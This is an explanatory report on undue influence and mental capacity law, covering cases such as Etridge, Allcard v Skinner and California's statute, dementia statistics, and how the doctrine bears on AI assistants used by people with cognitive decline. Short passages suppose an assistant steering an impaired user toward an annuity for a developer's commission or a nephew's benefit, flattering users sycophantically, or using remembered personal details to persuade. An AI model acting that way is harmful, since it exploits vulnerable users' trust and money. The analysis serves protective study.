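# Undue influence law and AI assistants for people with cognitive decline

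## Undue influence, capacity and AI assistants: the background

Undue influence is influence that overcomes a person's free judgment, and a court may set aside the resulting gift, will or contract. *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010) traces the doctrine to an English case of 1617. Francis Bacon, then Lord Chancellor, voided a deed and a will that a woman had obtained from an old and infirm man by feigning affection for him and turning him against his relatives. She had then used threats and cruelty to stop him from revoking them. Decision-making capacity is a separate concept, meaning the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Courts consider it when someone challenges a will, and clinicians consider it when they need a patient's consent to treatment.

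The legal concepts of undue influence and capacity developed for dealings between people. It is a much newer question whether they can guide the design of AI assistants, which converse in ordinary language and may also remember the user and act for them. The question is most pressing for users whose memory and judgment have begun to fail, because they may ask an assistant about a medicine, a will or a savings product and then have trouble checking the answer.

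### Two separate questions

Capacity concerns whether a person could understand a particular decision and weigh it, if somebody explained it to her properly. Undue influence mostly concerns what happened between her and somebody else, and whether the decision was really hers. The answers can differ even for one person and one transaction, though the two questions are easy to confuse because a frail person's case often raises both.

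In *Kicks & Anor v Leigh*, deputy judge Morris (2014) considered a gift by Joyce Smith, who was in her eighties and had poor eyesight and a poor memory. Her house in Oxford was sold in April 2010, and on her instructions the proceeds of £292,899.92 went into a bank account belonging to her daughter and son-in-law. After her death, two grandchildren challenged the gift on grounds of incapacity and undue influence. They lost on capacity. Mrs Smith had scored 23 on a common short test of memory and thinking, which her doctor read as very mild impairment. She had done badly on a second test, of short-term recall, but no expert explained what that meant for her ability to understand a gift. An independent adviser who had visited her five months before the sale had no concerns about her capacity.

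The grandchildren won on undue influence. The daughter and her husband had moved Mrs Smith to Kent against her wishes, put her in a care home, kept the rest of the family away from her and managed nearly every step of the sale. Nobody could show that she had received independent advice (from someone with no stake in the transaction) or had thought about how the gift would affect her will or her care fees. Morris therefore set the gift aside, although Mrs Smith may have been able to understand it.

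Undue influence does not require any impairment. Quinn and colleagues describe the California case of Odorizzi, a schoolteacher whom the police had arrested on a charge of homosexual activity. The next day his superiors came to his home and pressed him to resign, and he signed. When he sued to get his job back, he argued duress, fraud, mistake, incapacity and undue influence. The California Court of Appeal held that only undue influence fitted the facts. *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016), a review for psychiatrists who give evidence in such disputes, points to cults as a reminder that anyone can fall victim in the right circumstances.

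A person can also lack capacity without anyone having influenced them. A man with advanced dementia might sign away his house, unprompted, because he takes the deed for a hospital form. In *Re Beaney*, a 1978 English case that Morris summarises, a woman with very advanced dementia could not understand that she was making an outright gift. That finding concerns only her abilities, so it would hold whether or not anyone had pressured her.

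Susceptibility is how easily others can unduly influence a person. It is different from lacking capacity, as Mrs Smith's case shows, but *Assessing Undue Influence* offers the rule of thumb that vulnerability to manipulation rises with the severity of a person's mental deficits. Failing attention, memory and planning make it harder to act on long-held values and to judge whether an adviser is honest. Dependence on the influencer also increases the risk.

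### From ordinary ageing to dementia

The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) treats some lapses as typical of age, such as forgetting a name and recalling it later, making an occasional mistake with household bills, or sometimes making a bad decision from overlooking a detail. Signs of dementia are changes from the person's earlier abilities that disrupt daily life, such as asking the same question over and over, losing track of monthly bills, or using poor judgment with money.

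Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is cognitive decline beyond normal ageing that leaves the person largely independent. Friends and family can see the change and it shows up on tests, but the person still washes, dresses, shops and runs a household, if more slowly. Dementia is cognitive decline severe enough to interfere with independent daily life. In the mild stage, a person may still drive or hold a job but need help with finances or medicines. In the moderate stage, washing and dressing become difficult, and in the severe stage, the person depends on others for nearly everything. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause, though most people with dementia have more than one kind of brain change.

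The Alzheimer's Association stresses that people have good days and bad days, which can differ greatly. This is one reason to judge capacity as of a particular time. Depression, sleep apnoea and drug side effects can also cause symptoms that look like dementia but may go away with treatment. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) report in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* that only about 33% of people with MCI develop dementia within five years.

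How many people does this concern? The Alzheimer's Association estimates that 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and over have Alzheimer's dementia in 2026, judged by symptoms, which is about one in nine. The share climbs steeply with age:

| Age | Share with Alzheimer's dementia (US, 2026) |
|---|---|
| 65–74 | 5.2% |
| 75–84 | 13.8% |
| 85 and over | 35.8% |

MCI is more common. The Association estimates that roughly 20% of Americans over 65 have it, a figure between the 17% reported in a review of more than 30 studies and the 22% from a national survey. *Methodological adaptations for applying the Harmonised Cognitive Assessment Protocol diagnostic algorithm* reports a Northern Ireland study that classified 15.8% of 1,037 participants aged 65 and over as having MCI and 6.2% as having dementia. None of these estimates is very firm. The American figure for Alzheimer's dementia is extrapolated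 to the whole country from a study of one part of Chicago. It is slightly higher than a national survey's 2016 estimate for all dementias (10%), which cannot be right if both measure dementia the same way.

Few people with MCI know they have it. The Alzheimer's Association cites an estimate that only 8% of older Americans with the condition receive a diagnosis. Even among people whose Medicare billing records show dementia, only about half report that anyone told them. An assistant that waited for users to disclose a diagnosis would therefore miss nearly everyone with MCI.

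### What fails first

In Alzheimer's disease, memory for recent events and conversations usually weakens early. General knowledge and executive function (planning, solving problems and controlling emotions) also decline early, while thinking tends to slow later. Other dementias begin differently. Vascular dementia, which follows damage to the brain's blood vessels, may first cause trouble with planning or making decisions. Frontotemporal dementia often starts with a change in personality and leaves memory fairly intact, so a person with a good memory may still have poor judgment.

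Cognitive decline often shows in how people manage money, and the official description of MCI seems to understate this. The standard American psychiatric manual, as quoted in the review *Let Us Talk Money*, treats paying bills as an ability that people with MCI keep. But most of the studies in that review found that people with neurodegenerative diseases manage money worse than healthy people do, according to their own reports or those of someone close to them. Within MCI and Alzheimer's disease, the problems grew with the severity of decline. *Mild cognitive impairment and deficits in instrumental activities of daily living* reviews three studies that tested financial skills directly with a structured test, and in all three, people with MCI scored lower overall than healthy controls.

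The review *Cognitive, Emotional, and Daily Functioning Domains Involved in Decision-Making* describes a study in which people with mild cognitive impairment were tested every year for six years. They gradually lost basic money skills, knowledge about their own assets and skill with investment decisions, and their financial judgment declined most notably. Another study in the review found that healthy people with good financial judgment also tended to be good at calculation and daily money management. In patients with neurological disease, judgment could be poor even when these everyday skills were not. Somebody who can count change and read a bank statement may still be a poor judge of an investment, and a relative who sees only the everyday skills will not notice.

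Financial losses can start long before a dementia diagnosis. In *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) matched American credit records with Medicare data for about 2.4 million people, nearly half a million of whom were diagnosed with dementia at some point. They followed each person over time and compared those who were diagnosed with those who never were. The risk of a missed payment was higher in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis. People began missing credit card payments first. They began missing mortgage payments, which are fixed and predictable, about three years before diagnosis. Living with a partner gave partial protection.

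One year before diagnosis, the probability of a missed payment was 19.5% above its baseline, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. Roughly one person in eleven was behind on a payment, where one in thirteen would have been expected, so most people on the way to a dementia diagnosis were still paying on time. The study is strong evidence that the early stage carries a real financial risk, partly because it relies on lenders' records rather than the recollections of people with failing memories. But it does not justify assuming that a particular person with MCI has lost control of her money.

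According to Gresenz and colleagues, people may be harmed because they make worse decisions on their own or because they become easier for others to exploit. Credit records can't be used to tell these two causes apart.

### What assistants do, and who uses them

The best-known AI assistants are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Others work through a smart speaker or inside a bank's app, and some are companions designed for social or emotional connection. "Developer" here means the company that builds or offers the assistant.

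The most obvious ability of AI assistants is fluent conversation. An assistant can explain a hospital letter or an insurance policy in plain words, at any hour and as many times as asked, which helps someone who keeps asking the same question. It also means that a person can get much of their conversation from one source, whose errors are worded as confidently as everything else.

Many assistants can also store what a user tells them and draw on it weeks later, which is useful to a person with a failing memory. Chang and colleagues showed storyboards of imagined home assistants to older people, some of them in early cognitive decline. Those in decline speculated that an agent that knew them very well might speak up for their wishes when they no longer could. The same details, such as a dead husband's name or a fear of becoming a burden, would also be useful to anyone who wanted to persuade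 the user.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A sycophantic assistant may never propose a bad idea but simply go along with the user's own. It is hard to say whether this can amount to influence, because the typical influencer in undue influence law wants something and pushes for it.

Finally, some assistants can fill in forms, pay bills or move money if they have access to the right accounts. Given what Gresenz and colleagues found about missed payments, automatic help with bills could spare people with early decline a good deal of trouble. But the same access shortens the time between having an idea and carrying it out, which is often when a daughter or a bank clerk would have asked a question.

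Most older people still don't use chatbots, though use is growing quickly. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 23% of those aged 65 and over ever use chatbots. Only 7% used them daily, compared with about a third of adults under 50. In 2024, 12% of those aged 65 and over said they ever used chatbots, in response to a slightly different question.

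| What Americans aged 65 and over ever use chatbots for | Share of the age group |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 20% |
| Medical advice | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 2% |
| Companionship | 1% |

Companionship, the use that attracts the most worry, is thus very rare in this age group, or at least few people admit to it. But nearly half of chatbot users over 65 have sought medical advice from one. In an online survey by AARP, the American organisation for older people, 41% of AI users over 50 had asked an AI tool a health question. Confidence is less common than use, with just 6% of those over 65 telling Pew Research Center that they were extremely or very confident in using chatbots. Smart speakers, which are easier to use, were in 24% of the age group's homes.

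Pew Research Center reports these figures by age, not cognitive health, so they do not show how many people with MCI or dementia use an assistant. Multiplying one in five by 23% would be a mistake, because people in cognitive decline may well take up new technology less often than healthy people of the same age. But a person who began using a chatbot at 70 may keep using it as her memory declines.

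### An invented example: Ruth

Ruth, an invented person, is 78 and has mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Her AI assistant talks with her and pays her bills. After six weeks of conversation with it, she wants to move $60,000 into an annuity, a contract under which an insurance company pays an income in return for a sum of money.

In version A, the developer of the assistant earns a commission on the annuity.

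In version B, Ruth's nephew set up the account and wrote the assistant's instructions, the standing text that shapes how it replies to her. He would benefit if she bought the annuity.

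## What court cases and statutes count as undue influence

English judges built the doctrine of undue influence case by case and never gave it an exhaustive definition. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In the main opinion, Lord Nicholls asked whether one could fairly treat a person's consent as an expression of her free will. He thought it impossible to be more precise because people acquire and use influence over each other in too many ways.

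### Pressure and abuse of trust

Lawyers call overt pressure, such as a threat, actual undue influence. The resignation of the schoolteacher Odorizzi is an example. Quinn and colleagues list the signs of excessive pressure that the Californian court identified in his case: raising the matter at an unusual time, completing it in an unusual place, insisting on finishing at once, stressing the dangers of delay, using several persuaders against one person, and the absence of outside advisers. In England, a person who proves actual undue influence does not have to prove that the transaction harmed them, though people rarely sue over harmless transactions.

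In other cases the influencer abuses a relationship, possibly without applying any pressure. Someone who relies on a nephew or a solicitor to look after her affairs may sign whatever he puts in front of her. Lord Nicholls described such relationships as involving trust, reliance, dependence or vulnerability on one side and ascendancy or control on the other, and added that none of these words covers every case.

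*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is the classic example. Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood and took vows of poverty and obedience. Three days after becoming a member, she made a will leaving everything to its head, Miss Skinner, and she later handed over railway stock. After leaving the order, she sued to get her property back. The Spectator reported from the trial that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good though not legal advice, and knew exactly what she had done. The trial judge therefore found no undue influence. The Court of Appeal did find undue influence, but held that she had waited too long after leaving to recover anything.

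Lord Justice Lindley wrote in that case that courts undo gifts to protect people from others who would victimise them, not because the giver was foolish or imprudent. This doctrine therefore does not prevent a person with a failing memory from making a bad bargain, provided the bad judgment is her own.

Judges disagree about whether the influencer must have done something wrong. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means somebody has misused influence, and that a husband who is too hopeful about his business has not necessarily done so. But in *Pesticcio v Huet* (2004), Lord Justice Mummery said that courts do not need to find a dishonest or wrongful act, which would mean that good intentions are no defence. On his view, courts intervene as a matter of public policy when a relationship of trust has worked to someone's disadvantage and ordinary motives do not explain the transaction.

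### The two facts that shift the burden

Normally, the person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. Because abuse of trust leaves so little direct evidence, courts allow a shortcut, the presumption of undue influence. According to the House of Lords, it normally takes two facts:

1. The claimant placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
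2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the relationship between them does not readily account for it.

The other party must then produce evidence to counter the inference that he abused his influence. At the end of the trial, the judge still weighs all the evidence and decides whether undue influence took place. English courts apply this presumption to gifts and contracts that people make during their lives, but not to wills.

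Lindley described the second fact as a gift too large to explain by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. Without this requirement, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent and every client who agrees to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. If Ruth's nephew managed her money, he would not have to explain a $50 Christmas present from her, but he would have to explain a gift of $60,000 out of her modest savings. The more the gift harmed her, the better his explanation would have to be.

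Two cases about banks show how much depends on the facts of the relationship. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), a farmer had already pledged his farmhouse, his only asset, for £7,500 of his son's business debts. When the business got into more trouble, a bank official told Mr Bundy what he thought of it and advised him to increase the guarantee to £11,000. The official did not explain the company's true condition or suggest independent advice. The Court of Appeal refused to let the bank take the farm. Lord Justice Sachs reasoned that Mr Bundy had placed himself in the bank's hands, so the bank owed him a fiduciary duty (a duty to act loyally in his interest), and that its intentions made no difference.

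In *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985), Mrs Morgan also had no independent advice, but she lost. A bank manager visited her home for 15 to 20 minutes to get her signature on a mortgage, and talked to her for about five minutes. The loan was short-term and on normal commercial terms, and it saved the family's house. Lord Scarman held that the manager had never gone beyond the ordinary business of a banker and that the bank had not taken unfair advantage of her. Mr Bundy's case seems to differ because he was relying on the bank to tell him whether to sign at all.

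Lord Denning, one of the three judges in *Bundy*, also proposed a much broader principle, under which courts would give relief whenever someone without independent advice accepted very unfair terms because need, ignorance or infirmity had weakened their bargaining power. The other two judges did not adopt it, and Lord Scarman rejected it in *Morgan*, reasoning that protecting the weaker party to a bargain is essentially Parliament's job.

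For some relationships, courts drop the first requirement. They presume that a parent has influence over a child, a guardian over a ward, a trustee over a beneficiary, a solicitor over a client and a doctor over a patient, and they allow no evidence to the contrary. The claimant still needs a transaction that calls for an explanation, and the other party can still show that the influence did not produce the transaction. The presumption does not apply between husbands and wives, because large gifts between them are common. It also does not cover a child's influence over a parent, so an elderly mother who gives her house to her daughter, or whoever sues for her, has to prove from the facts that she trusted or depended on the daughter.

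### What independent advice can prove

The usual way to rebut the presumption of undue influence is to show that the person received independent advice before she acted. But a person can understand a gift and still be unduly influenced to make it, so the House of Lords treated outside advice as only one piece of evidence. Its weight depends on whether it freed her to decide for herself.

The adviser does not have to approve of the transaction. Lord Nicholls quoted a 1911 judgment that someone independent of the relationship must clearly explain the nature and consequences of the act to the person. A competent adult then decides whether to go ahead. The Court of Appeal had held that a solicitor in such cases must satisfy himself that his client is free from improper influence, and must refuse to act if she insists on a transaction that he could not sensibly recommend. Lord Nicholls thought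 that this went much too far. A solicitor who thinks the transaction is bad for his client should tell her, but she may go ahead for her own reasons. He should refuse to act only in exceptional cases, when it is glaringly obvious that someone is doing her a grievous wrong.

### When a bank must guard against somebody else's influence

The person who exerts the undue influence is often not the party who wants to enforce the contract. For example, a husband may persuade his wife to pledge their home for his business debts. If the business fails, a bank that never met her can claim the house. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), Lady Simler recounts how courts came to protect the wife against the bank as well as her husband.

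In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband falsely told his wife that a second mortgage on their home was limited to £60,000 and would last only three weeks. She signed the deed without reading it and without legal advice. When the company's overdraft exceeded £154,000, the bank tried to enforce the mortgage in full, but the courts allowed it to do so only up to £60,000. Under the new rule, as Tan (1993) summarised it in *Law Report*, if a husband used undue influence or misrepresentation to get his wife's guarantee, the creditor cannot enforce the guarantee unless it took reasonable steps to satisfy itself that she agreed freely and knew the true facts.

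Lawyers describe a bank that must take these steps as "on inquiry". Lord Nicholls admitted the phrase is a misnomer, since the bank does not have to inquire into anything. It cannot find out what a couple say to each other at home, and he expected many wives to be outraged if it asked. The House of Lords therefore chose a test that a bank can apply without knowing how much one person trusts another. The bank is on inquiry whenever someone guarantees another's debts and their relationship is not commercial. This rule covers a wife, an unmarried partner or a daughter, and an earlier court had applied the same principle to a junior employee who pledged her flat for her employer's company.

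Once on inquiry, a bank can explain the risks to the wife itself, at a private meeting. Banks avoid this, because they fear later disputes about what the manager said. They may instead rely on a solicitor, in which case Lord Nicholls required four steps:

1. The bank contacts the wife directly. It tells her that it wants a solicitor to confirm that she has received advice, so that she cannot later dispute the documents, and it asks her to name the solicitor.
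2. It sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the husband's present debts and the amount and terms of the new loan. If the husband will not consent to this, the transaction cannot proceed.
3. If it suspects that the husband has misled or pressured her, it tells the solicitor why.
4. It obtains the solicitor's written confirmation that he has explained the documents and what they could mean for her in practice.

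The solicitor has to meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. He should explain that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, tell her how much she would owe under the guarantee, and discuss what other assets could repay the debt. He must make clear that she has a choice, and ask whether she wants to proceed or have him negotiate better terms. He may act for the husband too if he sees no conflict of interest, which saves the couple money but makes the advice less independent.

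A bank that skips these steps cannot plead ignorance if the wife later proves undue influence. If the bank takes them but the solicitor advises her badly, she can normally sue only the solicitor.

Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* argued that this kind of advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases, so he set out the solicitor's duties in detail. Lord Bingham, another of the judges, expected the steps to remove nearly all risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. That seems right, because an explanation can correct a false belief but does not make someone less afraid. It may also do little for someone who has forgotten it by the time she signs.

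Courts treat joint loans differently. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, decided alongside *O'Brien*, a wife proved her husband's undue influence but still lost to the lender. The couple had borrowed jointly, supposedly to buy a second home, and the lender had no indication that the husband wanted the money to buy shares.

The loan in *Waller-Edwards* was of both kinds. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met Nicholas Bishop, a builder, in 2011. She owned a home worth about £600,000 without a mortgage and had savings of £150,000. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building, and in 2013 the couple mortgaged it. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan, just over a tenth, would pay off Bishop's car loan and credit card. It did not know that £142,000 would go to his former wife. After the relationship ended, Ms Waller-Edwards was living in a heavily mortgaged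 house with no savings and a small pension, and the bank claimed possession.

The trial judge found that she had acted under Mr Bishop's undue influence throughout. But he and two higher courts held that the bank had not been on inquiry, because the loan as a whole looked like a joint one. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a lender is on inquiry if more than a trivial part of a couple's loan visibly pays one partner's debts. As in *Etridge*, the judges preferred a simple trigger to assessing each couple, even though it makes banks take precautions for many people who do not need them.

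### The American rules

American courts took the doctrine from England in the nineteenth century and use it mostly in disputes over inheritance. The law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord explain the rule in *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation podcast for estate lawyers. In most states, a person who contests a will can raise a presumption of undue influence by proving a confidential relationship (one in which a person trusts another, who gains power over their decisions as a result) and suspicious circumstances around the transfer. The person who benefited then has to persuade the court that he did nothing wrong. If he was the dead person's lawyer or held another position of formal trust, the court normally assumes there was a confidential relationship. Otherwise the challenger has to prove it by reconstructing the history of a long relationship, usually after one of the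 two people has died.

Section 8.3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Property*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, follows the same pattern. Its comments suggest that a court looking for suspicious circumstances can ask, among other things, whether the person was in a weakened condition, whether the beneficiary helped prepare the will, whether anyone gave independent advice, whether there was secrecy or haste, and whether the new will differs sharply from earlier ones.

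California has gone further and written a definition into statute. Its older one dates from 1872 and speaks of taking unfair advantage of another person's trust, "weakness of mind" or distress. Quinn and colleagues found in 2010 that no American state had a clear definition in its probate code, the law on wills, estates and guardianship. They wanted one that courts and social workers could use while the influence was still going on. The resulting section, 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, took effect in 2014. As Hackard Law's *Undue Influence in California Estate Law* quotes it, undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that makes a person act, or refrain from acting, by overcoming her free will, and that results in inequity. Courts use the definition for wills and trusts as well as for elder abuse, and they must consider four factors:

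| Factor | What a court considers |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Whether she was, for example, old, ill, isolated, distressed, cognitively impaired or dependent on others, and whether the influencer was aware of this or ought to have been |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Status as, for example, a relative, carer, lawyer, health professional, spiritual adviser or expert |
| Actions or tactics | Control over medication, sleep, information or contact with others; affection, intimidation or coercion; haste, secrecy or claims of expertise in making changes |
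| Equity of the result | The cost to the victim, any departure from her earlier intentions, and whether what she gave was in proportion to what she received |

The tactics include affection, which is harmless in most relationships, so a judge has to read the factors together. Under the statute, an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. The factors are a good guide to what to look for, but the statute sets no threshold for how much of it amounts to undue influence. Quinn and colleagues had imagined a checklist of six to ten criteria, of which four to six would have to be present, but the legislature left the weighing to the court.

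### The argument for abolition

Some scholars think that no list can fix the doctrine. Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, argued that courts should stop applying it to wills because it is so vague that judges and juries rely on their own ideas of a proper family. She cites earlier critics, including Melanie Leslie, who argued that courts uphold conventional wills and strike down those that offend social norms, and Ray Madoff, who argued that the doctrine's real function is to keep wealth in families. Wills that leave money to a friend, a carer or an unmarried partner are most at risk of being struck down.

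Spivack also thought it was futile for courts to look for a purely free will, because every decision responds to circumstances and to other people. Even a man who hands his watch to a mugger is making a choice, as Thomas Aquinas would have said, because he prefers his life to his watch. This is a fair objection to the doctrine's language, but it matters less to how courts apply it, because *Etridge* and the Californian statute direct judges mostly to observable things, such as who relied on whom and whether ordinary motives explain the result.

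Spivack tested her view on a case that seems to call for the doctrine. Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania who lived alone and saw almost nobody else. He visited once or twice a day, drove her to appointments and did chores. She gave him power of attorney and made a will, drafted by his second cousin, that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. Jacobs used the power of attorney to transfer about $128,600 of her money to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh ended up living in squalor. After her death, a court found undue influence and rejected the will.

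As Spivack points out, the ruling came too late to help Lakatosh, and the money went to relatives who had largely left her alone. Lakatosh had called Jacobs an "angel of mercy". Spivack thought the court could have rejected the will on other grounds. She would protect old people through criminal enforcement and stricter formalities for wills. If legislatures want to keep money in families, she thinks they should do so openly by giving relatives a fixed share.

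Her point about timing is strong for wills but weaker for gifts and contracts, which people can challenge while they are alive, as Mr Bundy and Ms Waller-Edwards did.

### What happened in 175 Californian disputes

Horton and Weisbord have tested part of this criticism. They studied what they call the "new undue influence", which includes special presumptions against certain beneficiaries (such as carers and lawyers who drafted the will), civil claims for elder abuse, and double damages plus legal fees when the influencer acted in bad faith. California has all of these. Under the older law, an influencer had little to lose, since he kept the money if nobody sued and at worst had to return it and pay his own lawyers.

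The study covered 6,817 probate and trust matters from Alameda and San Francisco counties and found 175 undue influence cases. Of these, 100 included a claim under one of the new laws. Only nine reached a verdict. Judges sitting without a jury decided eight of them, and the alleged wrongdoer won every time. Tom Simmons, who reviewed a draft of the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that a claimant won one of the nine.

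Another 121 cases settled. California courts have to approve most settlements in such disputes, so Horton and Weisbord could read the terms of 57. For each, they calculated a success rate by dividing what the challenger received by what she would have received by winning at trial. The average was 31.5% for traditional claims and 51.9% for cases with a new claim. At those rates, a challenger with $400,000 at stake would have settled for about $126,000 with a traditional claim and about $208,000 with a new one.

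Simmons concludes that the new laws are working. The difference in settlements is statistically significant, but the laws may not have caused it. Lawyers may add an elder-abuse claim when the facts are worse, and those cases would have settled for more anyway. A high settlement also does not prove undue influence, since an innocent beneficiary may pay to avoid a trial. No challenger in the sample recovered double damages, so any effect the laws had came from the threat of those damages.

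Horton and Weisbord found no meaningful link between the outcome of a case and the parties' relationship to the dead person. Challengers from the family did no better than others. In four cases, the person accused of undue influence was the dead person's spouse, and the challengers called the marriage a sham. One of these weddings took place less than a week before the death.

These results are evidence against Spivack's claim of bias, at least for two urban counties in recent years, but they do not refute it. There were only nine verdicts, so almost all the evidence comes from settlements, which reflect what lawyers expected as well as what judges would have done. The results also do not answer her complaint about vagueness, because the meaning of "excessive persuasion" stays uncertain when so few judges have to give reasons.

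### What the court record misses

The 175 disputes produced only nine verdicts, so decided cases are a weak basis for conclusions about undue influence in general. Judgments are good evidence of what courts accept as proof, and they often describe in detail how one person influenced another. But they come from the few disputes that the parties could not settle. Appeal judgments are rarer still, and sometimes rest on facts that no court has established. In three of the eight *Etridge* appeals, there had been no trial, so nobody had cross-examined the wives.

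Horton and Weisbord could read the terms of fewer than half of the settlements in their study, even though the state is unusually open about them. *Trust Litigation* (Horton, Weisbord and Ryan, 2026) reports that revocable living trusts have replaced wills as the main American tool for passing on property, and that data on these trusts are much harder to find.

Many victims of undue influence never appear in court records. It mostly happens in private and without witnesses, as Quinn and colleagues note, and a person who still trusts the influencer has no reason to complain. Some undue influence doesn't involve money. Social workers told Quinn and colleagues about adult children with criminal records who persuaded a frail parent to move in with them, and about carers who supplied an old person with large amounts of alcohol.

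Finally, most disputes over wills start after the person who could best explain the decision has died, so the court hears from people who stand to gain or lose from the outcome. Courts can act while the person is alive if someone asks them to appoint a conservator, California's term for an adult's guardian, because others are exploiting her. The judge can send an investigator to talk to her, but must also decide how much of her freedom to take away to protect her.

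## How lawyers and clinicians assess capacity and susceptibility to influence

Before a court takes away a person's right to make decisions, it needs evidence about which decisions they can still make. Judges and clinicians have well-developed ways of testing this, but much weaker tools for assessing how easily other people can influence the person.

### The legal tests

The English test for wills comes from the Queen's Bench's *Banks v Goodfellow*, a judgment of 1870. John Banks, who had a history of mental illness and had spent time in confinement, left his property to Margaret Goodfellow, and the heir who would have inherited without a will challenged it. The court upheld the will because Banks's delusions had not affected it. According to Chief Justice Cockburn, a person making a will must be able to:

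- understand what a will is and what it does
- understand the extent of the property she is giving away
- appreciate the claims of the people she ought to consider

She must also have no mental disorder that distorts her feelings about those people or otherwise changes what she does with her property. *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence* (Economou and Kontos, 2023) calls this test ground-breaking because it separated capacity from diagnosis. A person with dementia can make a valid will if she meets the criteria.

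California's probate code has similar requirements, which *Assessing Undue Influence* describes as minimal. Keeping them minimal protects people's freedom to leave their property as they like. But it also means courts need the doctrine of undue influence as a "safety valve" for wills that a person had the capacity to make but that reflect someone else's wishes.

For decisions about health, welfare and money, professionals in England and Wales use the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. It begins with principles, three of which concern the assessment itself:

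1. Everybody must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have tried all practicable steps to help her.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she is unable to decide.

Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision by any means. Failing any one of these is enough. The cause must be an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and under section 2 a finding of incapacity cannot rest merely on her age or appearance.

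Two details of the test are important for people with failing memories. A person counts as understanding the information if she can follow an explanation suited to her, such as one in simple language or with pictures. She may also be able to decide even if she retains the information only for a short time. If Ruth lived in England, she would not fail the test just because she had forgotten the terms of the annuity by the next morning. But she would have to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of buying it and of not buying it, such as how hard it would be to get her $60,000 back.

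"Use or weigh" is the difficult part because the assessor has to judge how a person handles the information without penalizing them for a conclusion the assessor dislikes. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* (McWilliams, Ariyo et al., 2024) thought that even an unwise decision must have some sort of rationale, but knew of no scale that helps to find it.

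English law has two overlapping tests of capacity to make a will. Judges apply the older test when a person has made her own will, and the 2005 test when deciding whether a court can make one for her, as the Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* explains. In May 2025 the Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform, recommended using the 2005 test for both.

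The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) proposes making undue influence easier to prove. The presumption of undue influence does not cover wills, so a challenger has to prove coercion, which the report defines as pressure that overpowered the mind of the person making the will without convincing her. When the evidence is only circumstantial, courts usually conclude that somebody persuaded her legitimately. Under the proposal, a judge could infer undue influence if there were reasonable grounds to suspect it.

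The government has not yet changed the law. Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records the minister Sarah Sackman telling Parliament on 30 June that the government would take its time to consider the report. In late November, Rose's *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (2026) reported that the government had given its strongest indication yet that it plans to modernise wills. Disputes are becoming more common. The Law Gazette counts 11,362 applications to block probate (the official approval of a will) in 2024, 56% more than in 2019.

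### One decision at one time

A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision, not in general. In *Gibbons v Wright* (1954), the High Court of Australia said of contracts and transfers of property that the law has no fixed standard of sanity for all transactions, and that each party must be able to understand the general nature of the one they are making. A lawyer whom McWilliams and colleagues interviewed contrasted taking £20 to the shops with selling a house and giving the money to whoever suggested it. A social worker added that a person may be unable to decide what to eat but still able to sign a power of attorney, which lets someone they trust act for them.

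*A Comprehensive Approach to Assessment of Testamentary Capacity* (Kenepp, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians and courts expect more of a person who is dividing a large estate among many possible heirs. A widow with one house and one son may therefore keep the capacity to make a will for longer than a widow with three companies and two sets of stepchildren, even if their memories decline at the same rate.

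The timing of an assessment matters because a person's abilities vary from day to day and can improve with treatment. *Testamentary capacity and undue influence in older adults* (Nguyen, Brothers and Denburg, 2024) describes a case vignette in which psychotherapy for a mood disorder improves a person's ability to show capacity. For the same reason, an assessment at the time of the decision is more reliable than one an expert reconstructs from medical records after a death.

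Who assesses capacity depends on the decision. According to the mental health charity Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, friends and family can judge capacity for simple everyday matters, while a doctor may have to do so for medical treatment. Whoever needs the decision is legally responsible for the assessment, so a surgeon who wants consent to an operation must judge whether the patient can give it. The surgeon may ask a psychiatrist for an opinion but remains responsible for the judgment.

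### The four abilities that clinicians test

Many clinicians, especially in the United States, use a framework from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who distinguished four abilities. Here is what each would mean for Ruth and her annuity:

| Ability | What Ruth would have to do |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Explain in her own words that she hands over $60,000 and receives an income |
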